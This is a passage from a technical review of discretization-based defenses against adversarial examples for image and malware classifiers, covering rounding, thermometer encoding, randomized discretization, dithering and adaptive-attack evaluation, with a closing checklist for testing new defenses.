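Counting combinations also shows how much harder photographs are to protect than MNIST digits. In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels can change codes, which gives 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 140 trillion. (Chen and colleagues give 47 as the number of combinations, but their next sentence makes clear that it is the number of pixels.) For CIFAR-10 with 300 colours, the median image has about 300²⁷⁶ combinations, a number with 684 digits. An ordinary network misclassifies many images very close to any given image, so at least one of these combinations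 is likely to fool it.

### Too few levels or too many

Buckman and colleagues had expected that using fewer levels would increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with one-pixel images whose class alternates across many narrow stripes of brightness. Buckets much wider than the stripes mix both classes, so accuracy is poor. If the buckets are as narrow as the stripes, a small change moves the pixel into a bucket of the other class.

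Their CIFAR-10 results with plain rounding show both effects. The second column gives the share of values that can cross an edge at 2/255 if they are evenly spread. The other columns give the percent accuracy of retrained networks.

| Levels per channel | Within reach at 2/255 | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, 2/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
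| 2 | 2% | 80.38 | 46.44 | 78.35 | 38.32 |
| 8 | 11% | 92.27 | 28.13 | 87.24 | 46.89 |
| 16 | 23% | 94.22 | 13.84 | 87.65 | 47.18 |
| 32 | 48% | 94.81 | 6.10 | 87.60 | 47.13 |
| 256 (no rounding) | 100% | 95.01 | 4.20 | 87.25 | 45.50 |

Rounding to two levels per channel gave an ordinary network some real robustness but lowered its clean accuracy by almost 15 points. Adversarial training without rounding kept about the same accuracy under attack at four times the budget and classified more clean images correctly. Adding rounding to adversarial training raised accuracy by less than two points at best and lowered it by seven points at two levels.

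The number of values an attacker can flip doesn't fully explain how much accuracy a network loses. With two levels and a budget of 2/255, only about 48 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can flip, close to the 47 pixels that can flip in the median MNIST image. Yet the CIFAR-10 network lost 34 points of accuracy under attack, compared with 18 for MNIST at a budget of 0.3. A photograph reduced to eight colours is already hard to recognize, so a smaller change is probably enough to alter the network's prediction.

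*Dithering Defense* (2026) found a similar pattern on six example images, using a form of rounding that passes each pixel's error to its neighbours. With 3 levels, the network classified all six adversarial images correctly. With 6 levels, it predicted the attacker's class in several cases but still assigned some probability to the true class. With 20 levels, rounding hardly affected the perturbation.

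Coarse codes don't guarantee safety even on MNIST. Coutinho and colleagues attacked weightless networks by changing individual pixels just enough to cross a threshold, with a total L2 perturbation of at most 3. The attack succeeded on 62% of images with one threshold per pixel and on 95% with six, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

### Thermometer encoding is rounding in another code

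Chen and colleagues argue that all this applies to thermometer encoding, because it is colour-depth reduction with a more elaborate output. A 16-level code has 16 possible values, one for each bucket. Two brightness values get the same code exactly when rounding with the same bucket edges gives them the same level. The code therefore discards the same information as rounding, and an attacker can reach the same number of different inputs.

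The separate weights for each bucket can change how the network responds when a value crosses an edge, but they can't stop the value from crossing.

### Telling discarded information from hidden gradients

Rounding can raise accuracy under attack by removing the attacker's changes or merely by hiding the gradient. Only the first kind of protection survives an attack that works around the missing gradient, so testing with such an attack shows which kind a defense provides. Under these attacks, thresholded MNIST networks kept 64% to 81% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, while the accuracy of the thermometer network without adversarial training fell from 50% to 0% on CIFAR-10.

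A single attack may not be enough to measure how much protection rounding gives. Schott and colleagues tested the rounded MNIST network with an L2 budget of 1.5. Its accuracy was 84% under the label-only boundary attack, 50% under an iterative attack with numerically estimated gradients, 11% under the same attack with straight-through gradients, and 3% under all the L2 attacks together.

Goodfellow's staircase with 255 steps suggests a useful control for plain rounding. An experimenter can "round" 8-bit images to all 256 levels, which discards nothing. If accuracy under attack still rises, the attack is failing because it lacks a gradient.

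Where a proof is possible, it can show whether a network is protected without testing any attack. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds the inputs of networks that take only a few numbers, then runs the network on every possible rounded input. The result is exact and unaffected by floating-point errors, but the method is impractical for images, since even a digit with two levels per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions.

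Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided this enumeration for networks whose weights and internal signals are binary. They rounded each pixel in steps of 2ε, which usually left an attacker only two levels to choose from. They then wrote the network and the attacker's choices as one logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, which either finds values that make the formula true, and so give an adversarial example, or certifies that no adversarial example exists. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than exact verification of ordinary networks with the same architecture, and it verified a similar share of images in most cases. Standard adversarial training with PGD did not make the binary networks verifiably robust, so they had to change how the training handled gradients.

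Coutinho and colleagues derived a simpler certificate for one type of weightless network. The network splits the thermometer bits into groups, and each class gets a vote for every group whose pattern appeared in that class's training examples. If an attacker can change at most q groups, the winning class can lose at most q votes and a rival can gain at most q, so the attacker cannot change the prediction when the lead is more than 2q votes.

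Most of these proofs cover one image at a time. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, check all possible inputs at once for networks made of logic gates. A solver looks for two inputs that get different labels, even though their thermometer codes differ by at most a set number of bits per feature and the network is confident about one of them. If the buckets are equally wide, a change smaller than one bucket flips at most one bit, so proving that no such pair exists for one bit covers every change of that size. Their networks had at most 300 gates in each of three layers and classified records with 7 to 16 features, such as credit applications, whereas an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels.

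## Do randomized, adaptive and dithered variants hold up?

None of the variants below has kept high accuracy on photographs against an attack that accounts for every part of the defense. Randomized discretization, which adds noise before rounding, kept 29% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. A 2020 proposal meant to defeat BPDA was broken by its own designers' attack. The reported figures for dithering and confidence-dependent bit depth are better, but the adaptive attacks used to obtain them were incomplete or look weak.

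### Noise before rounding

An attacker who knows the bucket edges can work out exactly which pixels to push across them. The random cutoff for feature squeezing was an early attempt to make the edges unpredictable. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, randomized every pixel and also chose a new set of colours for each image. On ImageNet, with noise levels on the 0–255 scale, their defense works as follows:

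1. Draw 100 pixels at random from the image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 32 to their colours.
2. Choose five of these noisy colours as the palette, favouring colours far from those already chosen.
3. Add fresh noise of the same strength to every pixel in the image.
4. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest palette colour.
5. Classify the result with an ordinary pretrained network.

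The network needs no retraining, and the palette is fitted to each image. When Zhang and Liang used the same eight colours for every image in a smoothed version of the defense, accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 30.5% to 15.9%.

### Averaging over the randomness

Athalye and colleagues had broken random cropping with expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the randomness. If t is a random transformation and f the function under attack, the method uses

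∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

The attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients and takes one step. The average keeps the directions that help across most draws and cancels those that help in only one.

In an early test on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that random transformations no longer made the network more robust once the attack averaged gradients over 10 samples.

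The equation needs a transformation with a useful derivative, so it fails for rounding. Adding noise spread evenly between −8.5 and 8.5 to the earlier pixel of 100 before 4-bit rounding gives 102 in 15 cases out of 17 and 85 in the other two, for an average of exactly 100. If the pixel is 99 instead, the average is 99. The average rounded value therefore has a slope of 1, but each single draw still has a slope of 0, so averaging the slopes of the draws gives 0 instead of 1.

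The attacker has to combine EOT with BPDA or another smooth substitute. The noise helps the attacker because the identity function exactly matches the average rounded value in this example, whereas it only roughly matches a staircase.

### What the noise and the rounding each add

Zhang and Liang attacked a smooth version of their defense, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of the palette colours, and then tested the resulting images on the actual defense. They ran PGD for 10 steps and averaged 100 gradients at each step. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 ImageNet images.

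| Defense | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 2-bit rounding | 20.4 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Noise alone | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Noise, then rounding to the palette | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |

Plain rounding added almost no accuracy, and the palette without noise also left accuracy very low. Adding the palette to noise raised accuracy by 18 points at 4/255 but not at all at 1/255, though noise alone might do better at a different strength. When each used its best noise level, the smooth version of the full defense beat noise alone by 7.4 points at 1/255.

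Ten steps is a short attack, and it left the undefended network with 16% accuracy at 1/255, although longer attacks usually reduce such networks to almost zero. Zhang and Liang also used their substitute in both the forward and backward passes, which had worked badly against thermometer encoding. That choice seems to have mattered less here, since the real defense lost about as much accuracy as the smooth version. They also tried a different loss function, which lowered the smooth version's accuracy at 4/255 from 28.3% to 26.4%.

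They also tested the attacks that had won a 2017 competition, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a different base network. Randomized discretization averaged 72.4% accuracy against the top three attacks, compared with 55.1% for the competition's best defense. But 2-bit rounding also beat that defense, averaging 64.0%. The attacks were not designed for either rounding or randomized discretization, so these results are weak evidence of how either would perform against an adaptive attacker.

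### How much can noise guarantee?

Randomized discretization also comes with a proof, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. If the divergence between the noisy versions of a clean image and its adversarial copy is small, no network can treat them very differently.

Let M be the probability that the network gives the correct label to the randomized clean image, minus the probability of the most likely wrong label. Zhang and Liang proved that an attack can lower this margin by at most √(2·KL). The correct label therefore stays the most likely one if

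KL < M²/2.

(The numbered condition in the paper reverses the inequality, but the text before it is correct.) The defender can recover that label with high probability by running the defense many times and taking the most common answer. Since M cannot exceed 1, the divergence must always be below 0.5.

For noise alone, the divergence is at most nε²/(2σ²), where n is the number of values in the image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Rounding afterwards can only reduce it for a fixed palette, because processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. How much it helps depends on the pixel. Suppose the allowed levels are 0 and 1, σ is 0.15 and the attacker adds 0.1:

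- A black pixel contributes 0.22 without rounding. With rounding it contributes about 0.0025, because the noise rarely carries it past the cutoff at 0.5 with or without the attack.
- A pixel of 0.5 contributes 0.22 without rounding and 0.14 with it.

As with plain rounding, the protection depends on how far a pixel value is from a bucket edge. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, randomized discretization kept 94.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. Chen and colleagues had already proved a higher accuracy at that budget without noise, though they retrained the network.

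The guarantee is of little use for photographs because every pixel adds to the bound. A 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 values, so at a budget of 1/255 the bound for noise alone is about 131. Zhang and Liang found that rounding reduced the bound to roughly a third, or about 44, which is still almost 90 times the limit of 0.5. The divergence grows with the square of the budget, so the budget would have to shrink to about a tenth of one brightness level to meet the limit. Their measured certificates on ImageNet also stopped at about that point.

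### A bad substitute can hide the weakness

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) suspected that Zhang and Liang's attack was too weak because it used approximate gradients. They did not attack randomized discretization, but they showed how much approximate gradients can weaken an attack on another random defense, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT).

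BaRT applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order. The full set includes precision reduction and JPEG compression. Its designers attacked it by training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and taking gradients through those networks. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense and compared this attack with others on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

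| Gradient used by the attacker | Nearly all BaRT transformations | Only the differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Mostly trained imitations | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity function | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact wherever possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The trained imitations did worse than the identity function, which needs no training. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the imitation could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels farther than that. Another is that the imitations were trained on unaltered images but, during the attack, received images that other transformations had already altered.

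Exact gradients weren't enough for a strong attack either. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defense using only differentiable transformations and tuned it to be as robust as possible. On Imagenette, it kept 70.8% accuracy under a standard EOT attack but only 6.3% under their improved attack, which used a different loss and an optimizer better suited to noisy gradients. AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks, left accuracy at 85.5% even when combined with EOT. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the improved attack lowered accuracy much less, from 33.8% to 29.9%.

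Zhang and Liang's 29.4% is therefore an upper bound that might be far too high. More generally, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason to use it.

### Moving the output away from the input

BPDA's simplest substitute, the identity function, relies on the defense returning an image close to the original. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) set out to break that assumption with a transformation that would preserve the network's predictions, change the image a great deal, behave randomly and have no useful derivative.

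Their best version has two stages. The first is feature distillation, a form of JPEG compression whose rounding table is adapted to neural networks. The second lays a grid over the image and randomly stretches or squeezes its cells, which shifts many pixels and drops some. People and networks still recognize the object, but the output and input differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel.

Qiu and colleagues tested the new defense on 100 ImageNet images with a root-mean-square change of up to 0.05, or about 13/255. Each attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. BPDA with the identity function succeeded on over 90% of images against ordinary bit-depth reduction, but on only 2% against the new defense. Adding EOT raised this to 7%.

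Even that result was less favourable than it sounds, because the defended network's accuracy fell from 95% on clean images to 58% under attack. The attack put only 7 images into its target classes, but about 42 ended up with a wrong label. All of these would count as successes for an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

They then tried an attack that leaves out the compression when it computes gradients. It averages gradients over the random stretching, tests each result on the full defense, and keeps going until one works. After 50 rounds this succeeded on 40% of images. After 10,000 rounds, which took almost 20 hours, it succeeded on 90% and the network's accuracy was 8%.

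Qiu and colleagues considered this too demanding to be practical and suggested repeating the compression. With two compression stages, the attack needed 538 rounds to reach 50%, instead of 59. With three, it did not reach 50% within 10,000 rounds.

These difficulties arise for a crude attack. Moving pixels makes the identity function a poor approximation, but the attacker can still draw a random grid and compute the gradient through it directly, because each stretched image consists mostly of pixels copied or blended from known places in the original. The missing experiment is to use BPDA with the identity function for the compression alone, and exact gradients for the stretching. Sitawarin and colleagues' strongest attack on BaRT used much the same combination, with trained approximations in place of the identity function.

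### Dithering

Dithering is an old printing technique that uses patterns of a few colours to imitate many. *Dithering Defense* tests Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which works through the image row by row:

1. Round the current pixel to the nearest allowed level.
2. Subtract the rounded value from the value before rounding to get the error.
3. Add 7/16 of the error to the next pixel on the right. Add 3/16, 5/16 and 1/16 to the pixels below left, directly below and below right.
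4. Move to the next pixel and repeat.

Take the top row of a uniform grey area with a brightness of 0.3, and three allowed levels, 0, 0.5 and 1. Plain rounding turns every pixel into 0.5. Dithering gives this:

| Pixel | Value with error from the left | Rounded | Error | Passed to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.5 | −0.200 | −0.088 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0 | +0.213 | +0.093 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.5 | −0.107 | −0.047 |
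| 4 | 0.253 | 0.5 | −0.247 | −0.108 |
| 5 | 0.192 | 0 | +0.192 | +0.084 |

Across the whole area, the mixture of 0 and 0.5 averages about 0.3. If an attacker darkens pixel 4 by 1/255, its value drops just below the cutoff of 0.25 and it becomes 0. The error it passes on is now positive, so pixel 5 becomes 0.5. The two outputs have swapped places, and the average is unchanged. The researchers also blurred the result, which largely removes the pattern of dots.

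They applied this to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that developers use unchanged for many tasks, so retraining it for robustness would be impractical. The perturbation budget was 3/255. Their strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over copies of the image with blocks randomly flipped, rotated, resized or made noisy, so that the perturbation survives many kinds of processing. The table gives classification accuracy in percent. In the last column, the attacker knows that the defense rounds the image.

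| Defense | Clean | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 | 0.39 | not applicable |
| Rounding, 3 levels | 85.85 | 65.66 | not given |
| Blur | 90.83 | 69.72 | 67.37 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74 | 75.23 | 69.33 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, and blur | 90.83 | 79.55 | 77.33 |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 93.32 | 55.44 | 45.87 |
| Dithering, 8 levels | 93.71 | 6.42 | 4.85 |

Dithering clearly beats plain rounding on clean images, because it preserves shades that rounding destroys. It also did better under the ordinary SIA attack. Some of the protection at three levels is probably real, because with plain rounding only 12 of the 256 pixel values are close enough to a cutoff for a change of 3/255 to push them across.

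#### What the informed attack left out

The informed attack is much weaker than its name suggests. It rounds the image to a chosen number of levels, either at every step or half of the time, and uses a straight-through estimator for the gradient. The researchers tried 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 levels and reported the worst result for the defense. Their description of the attack doesn't mention passing errors between pixels or the blur.

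Three of their results suggest that this matters. First, the attack that always rounded hardly worked. It left an undefended network with 91.61% accuracy, while ordinary SIA reduced the same network to 0.39%. Half of the settings behind the "worst case" were therefore almost no test of the defense.

Second, matching the defense's number of levels weakened the attack. Against three-level dithering with blur, an attacker who rounded to three levels half of the time left 81.00% accuracy, while one who ignored the defense left 79.55%. The attack worked best with 12 levels. If rounding were a good model of dithering, using the defender's number of levels should have helped the attacker.

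Third, blur alone kept 67.37%. A blur is a weighted average with an exact gradient, so an attacker can treat it as another layer of the network. Blurring removes fine-grained noise but barely changes a perturbation that brightens or darkens a whole patch by 3/255. Dithering also preserves local averages, so such a perturbation should survive dithering followed by a blur.

An attack on the complete defense would use BPDA only for the dithering and an exact gradient for the blur. Without that test, the 77.33% is an upper bound, because the attacker knew only part of the defense.

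The researchers also found that dithering worked better on larger versions of DINOv2. With the largest version, a dithered image search scored 88.85 out of 100 under SIA, an attack that did not account for the defense. This was almost the same as the 88.91 it scored on clean images without dithering.

### Bit depth that depends on confidence

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) applies rounding to malware detection. The network receives 2,381 numbers that describe a program file. The defense rounds coarsely only when the network's confidence is low, to save computing time and keep accuracy on ordinary files.

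It measures uncertainty, U, by running the network ten times with random units switched off and looking at how much the answers vary. It then sets the precision:

- 8 bits if U is below 0.1;
- 6 bits if U is from 0.1 up to 0.3;
- 4 bits if U is 0.3 or more.

For uncertain files, a second part of the defense mixes in the prediction of another classifier, which uses features that should be harder to manipulate. Attacks evaded the undefended network 72.3% of the time on average. Adaptive bit depth alone lowered this to 44.5%, the second part alone to 42.1%, and the full system to 34.4%. Ordinary feature squeezing lowered it only to 58.2%. Adversarial training did better than the full system, at 28.6%, but took almost six times as much computing by the paper's estimate.

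The attack designed for the defense, which combined BPDA with EOT, succeeded 31.5% of the time, while the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 37.2% of the time. An attack tailored to a defense shouldn't do worse than a general one, so the comparison suggests gradient masking, although Chaudhary and Doppalpudi took the 31.5% result as evidence against it. The tailored attack made at most 50 queries per file, which may explain its poor result. The attacks were also weak against a network with no defense, where more than a quarter of attempts failed. Some of these attempts may have failed because the modified malware had to keep working.

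A more specific problem is that an attacker who makes the network confident in the wrong answer gets 8-bit precision, which means hardly any rounding. These tests ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with its confidence margin κ set to 0, so it could stop as soon as the network's prediction changed. Such borderline examples are the most likely to trigger 4-bit rounding. Sharma and Chen had evaded feature squeezing by raising κ, and the same change would be an obvious test here.

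Similar warning signs appear in a test of an input filter modelled on connections between cells in the retina. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the filter with a bit-depth reduction baseline, whose accuracy fell to about 10% under PGD. With noise added in training, a ResNet-50 behind the retinal filter kept 83.09% accuracy under PGD but only 75.71% under the one-step FGSM. The filter's advantage also disappeared when they let gradients pass through it during training.

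### Attacks written by language models

Designing an adaptive attack takes expertise, which is one reason new defenses often aren't tested against one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could design such attacks. They collected 51 working defense implementations from 46 papers, including feature squeezing, thermometer encoding, feature distillation and BaRT. For each, an agent (a language model that can write and run code) had to produce 1,000 adversarial images within the usual budgets. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy.

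The agent worked in four stages. This is how many of the 51 defenses the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through each stage:

| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

The agent's final success rate was 21%. When the agent could run a defense but could not make it differentiable, the cause was almost always a step with no obvious smooth substitute. In one case, it made up a gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which was nonzero but gave the attack no useful direction. Giving the agent the published attack on a defense didn't noticeably improve the results.

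Much of the difficulty came from the code. The same model broke 13 of 24 defenses that experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 21% figure doesn't estimate what agents can do now. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a defender can afford to run an agent against a new defense before publishing it, though a failed attack would be little evidence that the defense is robust. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success on their benchmark isn't a definitive break, because some of the implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

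### Tests for a new discretization defense

The failures above suggest a set of tests, in roughly this order:

1. Attack the undefended network with exactly the same code and budget. If it keeps more than a few percent accuracy, fix the attack first. This would have caught the dithering attack that left an undefended network with 91.61%.
2. Run the complete defense in the forward pass, including any blur, noise or second classifier. In the backward pass, use exact gradients wherever they exist and a substitute only for the steps that need one.
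3. Try at least two substitutes, one of them the identity function, and run each attack until more steps no longer help. Then add an attack that uses no gradients. Count an image as correct only if it survives all of them.
4. If the defense is random, increase the number of gradients averaged per step until accuracy stops falling. Also judge the defense by its average prediction, as *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends. A defense that misclassifies an image 1% of the time by chance will make at least one mistake in 300 tries with a probability of 95%, and an attacker shouldn't get credit for that. For the defense in that paper, averaging 150 runs gave a stable answer.
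5. If the defense depends on confidence or compares several outputs, attack it with high-confidence examples.
6. Count any wrong label as a success, as well as testing chosen targets. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and check the results for the usual warning signs of masked gradients.
7. Test each part alone. For rounding, this means the same pipeline without the rounding, and again with the 256-level control.
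8. Compare the result with an adversarially trained network at the same budget, and report clean accuracy for both.
9. Where the number of levels and pixels allows it, compute how many images are provably safe.
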